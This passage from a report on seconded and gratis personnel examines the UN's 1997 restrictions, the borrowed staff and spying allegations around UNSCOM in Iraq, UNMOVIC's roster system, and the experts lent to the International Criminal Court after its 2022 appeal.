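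The dispute was largely between North and South, although Inderfurth urged the committee not to treat it that way. Japan, an important exception, was alarmed that people who were not UN staff were occasionally making decisions, and it thought a regular recruit should be able to fill a post once it was in the budget. On the other side, Singapore shared many of the developing countries' complaints but cautioned against stopping the loans of personnel abruptly. In a second press release, the United Nations (1997) reported its view that restricting gratis personnel would not solve the shortage of money.

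The critics' objections to gratis personnel were stronger for routine work. Pakistan asked what special skill the peacekeeping department's logistics division needed that the UN could not hire, and got no satisfactory answer. In March 1997 the department had 24 gratis personnel in its financial management service alone. The defenders had a better argument for using them at the tribunals, where waiting for ordinary recruitment would have delayed investigations.

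### Resolution 51/243

On 15 September 1997 the Assembly adopted resolution 51/243 without a vote. The library summary of the United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997) sets out its main terms. The Secretariat must not seek gratis personnel for financial reasons or use them in place of staff for authorised posts. The Secretary-General may accept type II personnel in only two situations:

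- After the Assembly has approved a budget, they may provide expertise that the UN lacks for very specialised functions, for a limited and specified period.
- They may give temporary and urgent help with a new or expanded mandate while the Assembly is deciding what resources it needs.

The resolution gave gratis personnel the same obligations as staff and required the Secretariat to tell all member states when it needed someone. The Group of 77 had demanded that the Assembly approve every loan, but the resolution instead let the Secretary-General accept personnel under the new conditions and report to the Assembly each quarter.

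The resolution also led the Secretary-General to drop the support charge for type II loans. In the United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1998), he reasoned that a lent specialist would now occupy a post that member states had already funded, so there was no need to consider charging the lender. He also thought a charge inappropriate for urgent help, because those loans would be very short. The governments that had refused to pay the 13 per cent no longer faced the charge, but they could lend far fewer people. In resolution 52/234 of June 1998, the Assembly approved guidelines for applying the new rule.

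### Sending people home

The Secretary-General's withdrawal plan, the United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997), listed 204 type II personnel in service on 1 November 1997. Of these, 130 worked in the peacekeeping department, 59 in the two tribunals and 15 in other offices. The Secretary-General warned that withdrawing large numbers immediately would seriously jeopardise the peacekeeping department, and proposed to finish the withdrawal by the end of 1999.

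Many member states wanted to move faster. In April 1998 the head of peacekeeping, Bernard Miyet, announced a plan to convert 106 posts, open them to recruits from every country and stop using loaned staff by the end of that year (United Nations, 1998). The United States warned against any rapid phase-out that would weaken the department (United Nations, 1998).

A post-by-post review found that 36 posts in the department required officers in active military or police service. The department had 130 people on loan the previous November, so most of them were probably doing jobs that the UN could have filled by ordinary recruitment.

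However, ordinary recruitment took an average of 460 days, according to a delegate in the Fifth Committee, who doubted that the UN could meet its target. The Assembly later set a deadline of 28 February 1999. Five months before that date, 134 type II personnel were still in service, according to the United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1998). The peacekeeping department had 100 of them, about one for every three regular staff. Although the measure was meant to be temporary, 55 of the 134 had served for more than two years.

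The Yugoslavia tribunal cut its gratis personnel from 52 to 14 in a year, partly by trying to hire them. UN rules barred such personnel from taking Secretariat posts for six months after their loans ended, but the tribunal's caseload had risen sharply and it did not want to lose investigators and lawyers who knew the cases. The Secretary-General approved 17 exceptions to the rule, including one at the Rwanda tribunal, and 12 of the 17 people had accepted jobs by the time of the report. The exceptions made sense for the prosecutions, but they also showed how a loan could give someone an advantage in getting a regular post, which was one of Mwakawago's complaints.

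The Rwanda tribunal's number rose from 8 to 12, because it accepted seven more investigators from Canada and one from Switzerland under the exception for specialised skills. (The International Criminal Court, which is separate from the UN, would later borrow investigators too.)

### Departures on paper

The counts of 442 people in October 1996 and 204 in November 1997 cover different groups, so they do not show that the number fell by more than half. By the second count, the UN had stopped classing the Iraq commission's lent staff as type II, on the ground that they served under a separate regime reported to the Security Council. It had also moved humanitarian experts into type I and left out 80 members of a disaster assessment team whom it called on as needed.

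If the Iraq commission and the humanitarian office are left out of both counts, the total fell from 264 to 201, or by 24 per cent. Almost none of this fall came in the first weeks after the resolution. The UN's adjusted figure for 30 September 1997 was 295, 91 more than its figure for 1 November. The humanitarian office accounts for 81 of the difference, and six more were people in Nairobi's programmes whom the UN did not report until a year later. That leaves a real reduction of about four.

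The same problem affects the UN's claim that type II numbers fell by 55 per cent in the year to September 1998. Excluding the humanitarian office, they fell from 211 to 132, or by 37 per cent. The humanitarian experts do not seem to have been counted in the type I figures either. They were now covered by the rules for technical experts on non-reimbursable loan, a type I scheme, but the number of experts in that scheme went from 32 to 31 over that year.

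### The rule since 1999

The United Nations' administrative instruction *Gratis personnel* (1999) set out a procedure for applying the two resolutions, and the UN's human resources handbook still lists it as active. A department that expects to need specialised help must describe that need to all member states and give them two months to nominate people. The department then assesses the nominees by the UN's usual recruitment standards and should consider how widely it draws its personnel.

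A specialist can initially serve for up to a year. At each new budget, the department must review whether the work is still so specialised that the UN should not recruit its own staff for it. Someone helping with a new mandate can stay until six months after the budget's expected approval, and a longer stay normally needs the Assembly's consent.

The lender pays the salary, insurance and travel to the place of work, and the UN pays the support costs. Personnel on loan promise to take no outside instructions, and they also promise not to disclose confidential information, even after they leave. With narrow exceptions, they may not supervise UN staff. The UN can end a loan with a month's notice. To end one immediately in a serious case, it must seek the lender's agreement, but it can bar the person from the building in the meantime.

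These rules address most of the complaints about how the UN chose and supervised its gratis personnel. Cuba had wanted the Assembly to specify that type II personnel could come only from member states, but the instruction still defines them as people supplied by "a Government or other entity". That could include a research institute or a company, although only member states receive the notices.

Oversight has become looser since then. The Assembly at first wanted quarterly reports on new loans of personnel, but in a later United Nations resolution, *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities*, it asked for information every two years. According to *Approval authority*, a page of a UN operational manual last modified in 2022, the heads of UN departments and offices can now accept gratis personnel themselves. They cannot waive the six-month hiring bar, because the Assembly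 imposed it.

In the latest available figures, published in the United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025), the budget advisory committee counted 355 type II personnel over 2022 and 2023, almost three times as many as in the previous two years. The Secretary-General attributed the increase mainly to a need for specialised expertise, such as training people to use heavy equipment and deal with improvised bombs. This work fits the 1997 rule much better than processing claims did.

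The figure of 355 includes everyone who served at any time in two years, while the 442 of 1996 was the number in service on a single day, so the two are not comparable. In the new figure, an instructor who came for a few weeks counts as much as an officer who stayed throughout. The UN now converts the work of its consultants into full-time equivalents but has not done the same for gratis personnel. Even so, 355 people over two years is small beside the Secretariat's 36,757 staff at the end of 2023.

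Type II personnel had 86 nationalities in 2022 and 2023, up from 45 in 2014 and 2015. About 55 per cent were from developed countries, compared with 80 per cent of gratis personnel in 1996. Japan had the most nationals with 27, followed by the Democratic Republic of the Congo with 26 and Germany with 22. The United States, which had strongly defended the practice, had three, down from 37 in March 1997.

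But the experts' nationalities don't reliably show who pays for them. Japan, Norway, Canada and Australia together supplied a third of the type II personnel and technical experts on loan, or about 157 of 471 people. Only 86 of the 471 were nationals of those four countries, including four Norwegians, so the four lenders must have supplied at least 70 people from other countries. This may be a good way to bring in experts from poorer countries, but it means that the lenders are a less varied group than the experts.

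The figures stop at the end of 2023, so they cannot show how the UN's more recent cash shortage has affected its use of gratis personnel. Resolution 51/243 forbids managers to use a lack of money as a reason for seeking free staff. It does let them accept experts with very specialised skills that the UN does not have, a condition that becomes easier to meet each time a specialist leaves and is not replaced.

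## Iraq's weapons inspectors: from lent staff to UN employees

In 1997, the General Assembly told the UN to send its gratis personnel home, but the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which was responsible for disarming Iraq, kept borrowing most of its experts. They were one of the largest groups of gratis personnel, but the UN had stopped counting them with the rest. The borrowing continued until the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. By then, American officials had admitted that the United States had kept intelligence gathered through UNSCOM's work. The new commission had nearly the same task, but most of its staff were to be UN employees.

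### Borrowing for a six-month job

The Security Council created the first body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), in April 1991, after the Gulf War. UNSCOM had to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, supervise their destruction, and then monitor Iraqi industry to make sure nobody rebuilt them. The IAEA handled the nuclear side. Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat, led UNSCOM until mid-1997, when Richard Butler, an Australian, succeeded him.

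UNSCOM needed people who could dispose of nerve gas shells or recognise a disguised germ weapons plant, and the UN had previously had little reason to employ them. Biological weapons specialists were especially scarce. Only a few countries had any, and UNSCOM could not keep asking for the same handful of people.

The Council expected the work to be short because it thought Iraq would give up its weapons within six months, Ewen Buchanan, who joined UNSCOM as its spokesman in 1995, told Krasno (2001) in *Yale-UN Oral History Interview*. Ekeus gave a similar reason for the loans when he told Scoblic and Rice (2000), in *Shifting Priorities*, that the Council wanted an efficient, cheap and expert operation and did not want to create a permanent bureaucracy.

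Borrowing staff was also fast. If UNSCOM needed an interpreter of aerial photographs for six months, it asked a government for one. "We just asked people to come and they came," Buchanan recalled. A delegate later said that ordinary UN recruitment took 460 days on average. At that pace, UNSCOM's first inspectors would have arrived about nine months after their work was supposed to be finished.

Some lent staff did not bring a rare skill. Buchanan, for example, had already left the British Foreign Office when a former colleague offered him the UNSCOM post, which the Foreign Office would pay for.

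UNSCOM had little money of its own. Governments paid the professional staff, while UNSCOM paid the secretaries, accountants and travel clerks and gave inspectors about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs. France supplied gas masks and protective suits, Britain supplied computers and Germany provided helicopter support. About $60 million from frozen Iraqi assets covered other expenses for three or four years, after which UNSCOM relied mainly on cash from the Gulf states. Ekeus complained that he had expected to run an organization but spent much of his time raising money for it.

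The shortage ended after 1996, when UNSCOM began to receive 0.8 per cent of the revenue from Iraqi oil sales under UN control. The Council had chosen that share to cover running costs of about $16 million every six months. The Council later let Iraq sell more oil without changing the percentage, so UNSCOM took in far more than it spent. The shortage had been one of the main reasons for borrowing inspectors, and UNSCOM could probably have hired some itself by then, but it kept borrowing them.

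Buchanan conceded that UNSCOM's teams had a Western, English-speaking bias. He blamed this on many other governments turning down UNSCOM's requests for experts because they had none, could not spare them or could not afford to lend them. China offered experts only after Butler took over.

The lent inspectors achieved a lot. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reported to the Security Council that UNSCOM had destroyed or otherwise accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles Iraq had imported. UNSCOM also supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full existence Iraq had hidden until 1995. A panel chaired by Celso Amorim, a Brazilian ambassador, concluded that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone. Eleven of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and so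 were partly assessing their own work, but later searches of Iraq supported the panel's conclusion.

### What was behind the spying charges

Iraq had called the inspectors spies since 1991, and reports in American newspapers in early 1999 made the charge much harder to dismiss. According to the reports, governments shared intelligence with UNSCOM, supplied it with listening equipment, and placed their own agents among its inspectors. Only the last of these practices is strictly a problem of secondment, and there is less public evidence for it than for the eavesdropping.

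UNSCOM needed intelligence from governments, and the Security Council had asked them to help. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane with a crew and provided satellite photographs. According to Time in January 1999, Butler said that at least 40 other countries also contributed. This was proper as long as the information went to UNSCOM and UNSCOM decided how to use it.

That became harder after 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and described how Iraq was hiding its weapons. The security units that hid them also guarded Saddam Hussein. They used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for hidden weapons would also learn how he protected himself.

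A *Washington Post* story of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, describes what followed. Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US marine officer, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders. Ekeus approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings. Ekeus said he had warned Security Council members early in 1997 that the search for weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam Hussein.

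In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. It installed automatic equipment that sent the signals by satellite to its eavesdropping service, the National Security Agency. Washington gave the material it considered relevant to UNSCOM's work only to Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, and kept the rest. UNSCOM could not tell whether it was getting everything it should. At one point its officials were so suspicious that the Americans let them inspect the raw material at the agency.

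American officials confirmed this in January 1999, after denying that the United States had used such intelligence for its own purposes. They called the extra information a bonus from a legitimate operation. They blamed Iraq for assigning the same units to guard both the weapons and the regime, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. A White House aide told Time that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq."

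The Council had asked UNSCOM to find banned weapons, not to help one member state learn about the president's guards, though the aide was right that inspecting a country that hides things looks a lot like intelligence work. Newspapers reported that the information had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998, but American officials said it had been of little use against the regime.

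On 2 March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported a separate and more serious operation. In 1996 UNSCOM had arranged to send pictures from cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. The American technicians who installed and ran the equipment hid antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer pointed out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this differed from the eavesdropping Washington had admitted, because UNSCOM did not know about it and the information had nothing to do with banned weapons. The *Post* relied on unnamed officials and classified documents, and the White House would not comment directly.

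This second operation depended on lent staff as well as on equipment. At least two technicians whom the United States had lent to run the cameras were CIA employees, according to the *Post* report as summarised in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. If so, the CIA gained its access through secondment.

### Spies among the inspectors

Several governments sent intelligence officers to serve as inspectors. Time named France, Britain and Russia, and reported that one of the Russians was a senior KGB officer. This does not prove that they spied while working as inspectors. People who know how states hide weapons often work for intelligence services, and UNSCOM would have lost some of the skill it most needed if it had refused them.

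American officials insisted in the *Post* story of 8 January that no American inspector reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's own channels. But the day before, according to Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness*, the *New York Times* had reported other American officials as saying that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Ritter went further, claiming that a team with nine CIA officers was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it. He did not offer proof of all his claims.

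Åke Sellström, a Swedish former inspector, thought that some of his colleagues had probably spied for their governments. In 2002, according to the NZ Herald, he told Swedish television that one team member had made too many copies of documents and that others had visited their embassies at night, which they were not really allowed to do. His account suggests spying but is far from proof.

Much of the leakage may have been less deliberate. Ekeus accepted that some of what inspectors learned might get back to their governments, and Buchanan called this "impossible to police." An army chemist who goes home after three months in Iraq cannot forget what was in the factories, and a superior is likely to ask about it. A confidentiality agreement would make the chemist more careful, but UNSCOM would rarely find out about a breach.

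UNSCOM's leaders denied the main charge. "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not!" Butler told reporters, quoted in RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). In a *Boston Globe* report republished by the Global Policy Forum, Ekeus insisted that UN inspectors, not the United States, had run the surveillance. Both men denied knowing about the hidden antennas.

Ekeus's answer is credible for the period before March 1998, when inspectors still carried the scanners, and Ritter agreed with him about that period. Butler's answer is harder to accept in full. He may never have approved spying for the United States, but he received extracts from a system the Americans controlled, so he must have known they could keep whatever they liked.

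In July 2002 Ekeus was much blunter, telling Swedish Radio that the United States and other countries had manipulated the inspections for their own ends (BBC News, *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'*, 2002). He said the Americans had wanted to know how the Iraqi security services were organised and where Saddam Hussein was. His account carries more weight than the anonymous stories of 1999 because he had run UNSCOM for six years and generally defended its record.

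UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan could not settle the matter. On 6 January 1999 his spokesman said that Annan's office had "only rumours" and that the Security Council, not Annan, was responsible for overseeing UNSCOM. In the same statement, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (United Nations, 1999), the spokesman acknowledged that UNSCOM could see classified American intelligence but Annan and his staff could not. The United States, which was accused of misusing UNSCOM, helped oversee it as a member of the Council.

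Iraq had stopped the inspections in August 1998 and banned monitoring that October, and the last inspectors left on 16 December, just before the American and British air strikes. The disclosures therefore did not end the inspections, but they made it much harder to send the same people back. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, reported that UN officials and diplomats also feared damage to other disarmament work. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Russia came to oppose any role for UNSCOM's staff in a new body.

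### A "clear United Nations identity"

The Security Council had asked Amorim's panel how to restart the inspections. The panel accused nobody of spying, but it proposed a "renovated UNSCOM" with a "clear United Nations identity", run with full independence and rigour so that others would believe its results.

The panel wanted the new body to limit its use of cost-free personnel and employ people directly wherever it could. All staff would be international civil servants under Article 100 and would sign enforceable agreements. Specialists from a roster would supplement the permanent staff.

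The panel also proposed rules for intelligence and equipment. Governments could give the inspectors intelligence and discuss it with them, but the inspectors should not supply intelligence in return. The UN should buy monitoring technology independently, strengthen its own laboratory analysis and draw its own conclusions from satellite images. Changing the inspectors' contracts alone would not have prevented the use of hidden antennas or the reliance on a foreign agency for all the decoding.

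Ekeus thought the contrast with UNSCOM was exaggerated. He told Scoblic and Rice that his lent inspectors had signed contracts with the same obligations as other UN field staff, and that the new body would be no more of a UN operation than the old one. He was probably right about the contractual obligations, but the lent inspectors still depended on a government for their salary and next promotion, and Iraq could always cite that dependence.

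### UNMOVIC and its trained roster

On 17 December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, became its chairman. His staffing proposals are in the UN Security Council's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000).

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC, as planned |
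|---|---|---|
| Professional staff | Mostly lent and paid by governments | Mostly UN employees under Article 100 |
| Short-term specialists | Supplied by governments on request | Trained people from a roster, on UN contracts |
| Cost-free experts | The usual arrangement | Only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval |
| Nationality | Mainly Western in practice | The broadest possible geographical base |
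| Intelligence | Recordings went to governments for decoding | Governments could provide it but get none back |

The roster was the most original part of the plan. Specialists first took UNMOVIC's training, which covered weapons, related civilian industries, monitoring methods, safety, national sensitivities and how to handle hostile situations. UNMOVIC then added them to the roster, and most presumably went back to their ordinary jobs. When an inspection team needed their skills, UNMOVIC called them up and gave them UN contracts.

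The roster kept much of what made loans attractive. UNMOVIC could use a missile engineer for a few weeks without creating a permanent post, and it could judge the engineer during training instead of relying on a government's recommendation. The UN, not the engineer's regular employer, paid for the mission. But the employer still had to release the engineer, who would usually return to the same job afterwards, so it kept its influence over the engineer's career.

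Blix also tried to control how intelligence came in by allowing only the chairman and one office to receive it from governments. The official in charge of that office would assess its value and share sensitive material only with the chairman and people the chairman named. These rules mattered at least as much as the contracts, since most of what the United States admitted in 1999 concerned who received the recordings.

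The UN could afford the new arrangement because Iraqi oil sales funded UNMOVIC. Ekeus remarked that it would "not see one cent from the UN." Member states therefore never had to decide whether independent inspectors were worth higher dues. The IAEA's inspectors, by contrast, depend on member states' dues.

The change also meant a loss of experience. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and Blix expected that more might follow. Those still there on government contracts had to compete with outside candidates for UN posts. Blix hoped that some would stay or at least pass on what they knew. UNMOVIC also inherited UNSCOM's archives and database, which limited the loss.

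The new contracts probably caused only part of this loss. Inspections had been suspended for nearly sixteen months, and governments had little reason to keep paying experts to wait in New York. Staff on loan are easy to recall when work stops, so some of the experience was lost because of the old system.

### UNMOVIC in Iraq

Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC until November 2002, so Blix had more than two and a half years to recruit and train people. UNSCOM had been expected to finish its job in six months. UNMOVIC therefore shows that an inspectorate can employ its own experts when it has time and money, but not that UNSCOM could have done so in 1991.

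UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months, until the UN withdrew them in March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion. In February Blix told the Security Council that they had found no banned weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. The inspectors then supervised the destruction of dozens of Al Samoud 2 missiles, which could fly farther than the Council allowed. After the invasion, an American-led search found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons either.

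The inspectors were right, and they reported what they found while the United States was insisting that Iraq had banned weapons. Americans were the largest national group among them, with 30 inspectors by Blix's count in November 2002, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy. The inspectors' reporting is good evidence that UNMOVIC was independent, but weaker evidence that UN contracts were the reason, because UNSCOM's lent experts had also done much of their job well and Blix had changed the intelligence rules at the same time as the contracts.

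The two bodies also faced different conditions. UNSCOM spent years looking for weapons that Iraq was hiding, whereas UNMOVIC arrived when few were left and Iraq was under threat of invasion. Iraq's better cooperation in 2002 may have had very little to do with who paid the inspectors.

The new contracts did not end suspicions of spying. As the inspectors arrived, Blix said that he could not rule out spies on his team and that he would remove any he found. In January 2003 Saddam Hussein accused UNMOVIC's inspectors of intelligence work, much as Iraq had accused UNSCOM's. No disclosures like those of 1999 seem to have emerged about UNMOVIC's inspectors, but they were in Iraq for only a few months, while UNSCOM's were there for more than seven years.

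## Investigators lent to the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It is separate from the UN, but its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, has a similar restriction on gratis personnel. Countries agreed on the treaty in 1998, while the UN was sending its own gratis personnel home. In 2022 the court's Prosecutor tested the restriction by inviting every member state to lend him experts.

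### What the rules allow

Under Article 44(4) of the *Rome Statute*, the court may use gratis personnel "in exceptional circumstances". Only member states, intergovernmental organizations and non-governmental organizations may offer them, which excludes companies and non-member governments, such as that of the United States. The Prosecutor can accept offers for his office but must follow guidelines set by the Assembly of States Parties, which is made up of the member states.

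The ICC Assembly of States Parties adopted its *Guidelines for the selection and engagement of gratis personnel* in 2005, borrowing heavily from the UN's 1999 instruction. As at the UN, lent experts must have very specialised skills that the office lacks and does not need all the time, and they may not replace staff in regular posts. The office must tell member states what it needs and, unless the need is unforeseen, give them three months to nominate people. A loan lasts up to a year at first, with a review at each new budget. The guidelines also provide for annual reports to the Assembly.

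The lender pays the expert's salary, insurance and travel, as at the UN, but it also pays the court a support charge of about 13 per cent of the cost of a mid-level professional. The court can waive this charge for a lender that cannot afford it.

The UN may also borrow staff when it urgently needs help with a new mandate, but the guidelines left out this ground. The court therefore has a weaker case than the UN would for borrowing investigators when ordinary investigative work suddenly increases.

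### The appeal of March 2022

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 7 March Karim Khan, the court's Prosecutor since June 2021, asked all member states for money and national experts. *Statement of ICC Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan QC* presents the request as help for every investigation and trial then under way, not only the new investigation in Ukraine.

Twenty-one states had offered to lend experts by May 2022, and 20 had offered money, according to a statement by ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan in Diplomat Magazine. That month he sent 42 investigators, forensic experts and support staff to Ukraine, the largest field team in his office's history. HSToday quoted him thanking the Dutch government for lending a "significant number" of them.

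Amnesty International's *Secondments of investigators to the OTP* reported that states had committed 74 experts to the Office of the Prosecutor (OTP) by late September. Few of those states had said publicly what kind of experts they were offering. Britain had offered seven legal experts and two police officers skilled at gathering intelligence from public sources. Canada had raised its offer of police and other law enforcement experts from three to ten.

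The office had been understaffed since well before the invasion. In 2020 an independent review commissioned by the Assembly found that its investigation division had 87 fewer full-time staff than it needed for basic work. Smith (2022), speaking for the campaign group No Peace Without Justice, thanked the states that had responded but told the court's budget committee that the Prosecutor should never have had to ask. The Coalition for the ICC (2022), a network of non-governmental organizations, treated the appeal as confirmation that the court was chronically underfunded.

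If they were right, the Prosecutor had good reason to want more investigators but would have had difficulty showing that the circumstances were exceptional, because the shortage was normal. Amnesty cited a legal commentary on Article 44 that concluded that budget difficulties alone would not justify using gratis personnel.

### Who came, and what they cost

The Assembly's budget committee has since published regular counts of secondees. In September 2023, the office had 60 secondees from 19 states, including 20 investigators, ten analysts, six lawyers and five prosecutors (ICC Assembly of States Parties, 2023). The following year's report mentioned forensic and computer experts and specialists in crimes against women and children (ICC Assembly of States Parties, 2024).

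| Date | Secondees serving | Total since the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 60 | Not given |
| March 2024 | 59 | 94 |
| March 2025 | 42 | 126, including some yet to arrive |

The latest count appears to be from March 2025, in the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2025). The report describes the number of secondees as "relatively stable" since 2022, although it had fallen by 30 per cent in eighteen months.

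Of the 126 people, 112 came from the UN's Western European and Others group, which includes Canada and Australia. Twelve came from Eastern Europe and two from a single country in the Asia-Pacific group. None came from Africa or from Latin America and the Caribbean, although the court was handling cases from Mali and Uganda at the time. The imbalance was worse than at the UN in 1996, when developed countries supplied 80 per cent of gratis personnel.

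In December 2023 the Prosecutor announced a trust fund to help poorer member states lend staff to the court. The Netherlands gave it €500,000 and Britain about €203,000. By the end of March 2025 the fund had spent nothing. The court had been talking to eligible states, so money may not have been the only obstacle. A small justice ministry may be unable to spare an experienced investigator even if someone else pays the salary.

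The value of the loans can only be estimated roughly. In April 2026 the ICC (2026) advertised a professional post requiring five years' experience at a minimum net salary of €90,792. At that rate, the work of the 42 secondees in March 2025 would be worth about €3.8 million a year, or 6 per cent of the Prosecutor's budget of €62.2 million. Some secondees probably earn less than this from their home employers, but the estimate also leaves out pensions and insurance.

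In 2005 the court expected that any support costs it had to bear would be small. In 2023 the budget committee found that induction, medical checks and training for secondees had created extra work and expense, mostly for the Registry, which runs the court's administration. The committee did not give a figure for the expense.

The money that states gave alongside the experts also created costs for the regular budget. The Prosecutor's main trust fund had received €34.8 million by March 2025, more than double the original target, and spent much of it on technology for handling evidence. As an example of the resulting costs, the committee cited €800,000 that the Registry requested from the regular budget for 2024, including €463,000 for cloud computing. The fund paid a support charge of 6.5 per cent, but the Prosecutor's office kept all of it. The committee suggested raising the charge to 13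 per cent so that the Registry would get a share.

### Specialists or substitutes

In 2022, Amnesty doubted that the loans met the guidelines, because the court already employed investigators and lawyers with experience of international crimes. The 2023 figures give that doubt some support, since just over half of the secondees were investigators, lawyers or prosecutors, who do the everyday work of a prosecutor's office. Some may have had rare skills that were not evident from their job titles.

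The Prosecutor changed his approach in March 2024, when he asked states for more specialised and technical people. He wanted secondees to cover technical areas that were clearly separate from the office's core investigative and analytical work. The guidelines had required much the same since 2005, so the request looks like an admission that earlier secondments had not kept the two separate.

The need for specialists can also be permanent. A court that investigates mass killings will always need forensic scientists, but in 2024 the office's forensic section relied on temporary help for almost two thirds of its staff, with six approved posts and 11 more experts on rotation or secondment.

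At first the court may have had little alternative to borrowing staff. In September 2023 its reserve for unforeseen expenses held €2.2 million, and costs related to Ukraine were expected to use up all of it. Hiring 60 people at the advertised salary would have cost about €5.4 million a year. Even Amnesty accepted that the Prosecutor could borrow staff for a new investigation as a last resort, once he had no money to recruit and the reserve was empty.

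This defence had weakened by 2024. The court left €6.7 million of its budget for temporary staff unspent that year, and the committee traced an important part of the underspending to the Prosecutor's office. Some of the savings went on individual contractors and pay rises, so the office could not simply have hired 60 people with the money. But the main reasons for the underspending were unfilled positions and slow recruitment. The court took 120 days on average to recruit someone in 2024. That delay explains why an office would borrow investigators in the first weeks of a war, but not why it would still be borrowing them two years later.

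### Who chooses the cases

Amnesty's most serious objection was that states would lend people only for investigations that suited them. Some victims would then get a large, well-equipped investigation while others waited for a small and overworked team. Amnesty also warned that investigators from NATO countries would strengthen the accusation that the court was NATO's legal arm if they dominated the Ukraine case.

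Critics had already made similar complaints about money. The Irish Times' *International Criminal Court is warned that its legitimacy is being damaged* (2023) contrasted states that persistently failed to pay their dues with others that pledged extra for situations they supported. It added that in 2022 the Assembly had approved a budget increase only slightly above inflation and far below the court's request. Ukrinform's *ICC to ask for extra funds to investigate Russian war crimes* reported that Britain and the Netherlands then hosted a conference in London to raise money specifically for the court's work in Ukraine.

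The timing of the loans also suggests that the war in Ukraine prompted them. The office had been short of investigators for years, but 21 states offered people within about three months of Russia's invasion. They may partly have been responding to a direct request, but the same request would probably have drawn fewer offers without the war.

The Prosecutor responded by pooling the experts. States could offer people, but his office would assign them according to its needs and their experience. In September 2023, secondees were working in 13 of the office's Unified Teams, which bring together the investigators, analysts and lawyers on a case, and in several specialist teams that work across cases. By spring 2024, the office had placed secondees in 27 teams, counting both kinds.

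The loans clearly did not all go to Ukraine, so the pooling was real. But the number of teams does not show whether the other investigations got a fair share. If the 27 teams refer to the 59 people then serving, one team could have had 33 of them and every other team just one. Even a count of secondees on each case would not show whether lenders had shifted the court's priorities, because the office could have put secondees on older cases and moved its own staff to Ukraine, or done the reverse. The figures the budget committee discusses do not settle the question, which would require comparing the total staff on each investigation before and after the appeal.

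Pooling also leaves lenders with some influence. Either side can end a loan with a month's notice, and a lender can decline to renew it. In September 2023 the office had indications that states might extend or replace 25 of its 60 secondees in 2024, but no confirmation that any would stay beyond that year. A Prosecutor who assigned a country's detectives to a case their government disliked would have reason to worry about the next renewal, though there is no public evidence that a government has threatened to withhold renewal for this reason.

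### Protecting independence

Each secondee signs an oath of office and a confidentiality undertaking, and reports to the head of a team. The guidelines' limits on outside instructions, disclosing information and supervising staff closely follow the UN's. Amnesty called the court's measures important but was not convinced they were enough, because it expected most lenders to be powerful Western states, which could expose the court to accusations of bias and political control.

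The court's controls on donated money were weaker. Its external auditor, South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection, found in the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Performance Audit Report on Trust Funds* (2025) that the court had not obtained declarations from some donors that their gifts would not compromise its independence. The wording of the safeguards also varied by donor, and the court had no clear criteria for judging in advance whether a gift might compromise its independence. The audit did not cover secondees, but several governments supplied both people and money.

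The choice of cases is a harder problem than the loyalty of individual secondees. A trial offers some protection against a secondee who distorts evidence, because defence lawyers can challenge it, but it cannot help victims whose case never reaches court for lack of investigators.

### After the surge

The Prosecutor's office was still looking for people in 2026, when its *Secondment Specialised Profiles Needs Assessment 2026* (2026) asked for 42 experts in 19 fields, including six investigators who can recover evidence from computers and phones, 14 other forensic specialists, two military lawyers and a drone expert. Most of these requests fit the guidelines far better than a general call for investigators. One exception is the request for a public information officer, a role much like that of the communications officer Britain lent to the IAEA.

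The list also suggests that the office wanted help with work well beyond Ukraine. Arabic was required of four online investigators and "highly sought after" in three analysts of public sources. But states decide which of these requests to meet.

The states that lend investigators seem to be losing interest. The court's budget committee expected the number of secondees to fall further in 2026 and warned that the loans might eventually stop. The court's vacancy notice of April 2026 put the total number of secondees so far at "more than one hundred and twenty", while the committee had counted 126 past, present and confirmed future secondees a year earlier. The figures are too imprecise to compare closely, but they suggest that few new secondees arrived in between.

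The court planned to keep the secondees' knowledge by having them train its staff and by recruiting where necessary. Replacing all 42 secondees serving in March 2025 would cost about €3.8 million a year, by the rough estimate above. The Prosecutor's office asked for an increase of €1.6 million in the proposed 2026 budget, published by the ICC Assembly of States Parties.

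## Seconded national experts in the European Commission

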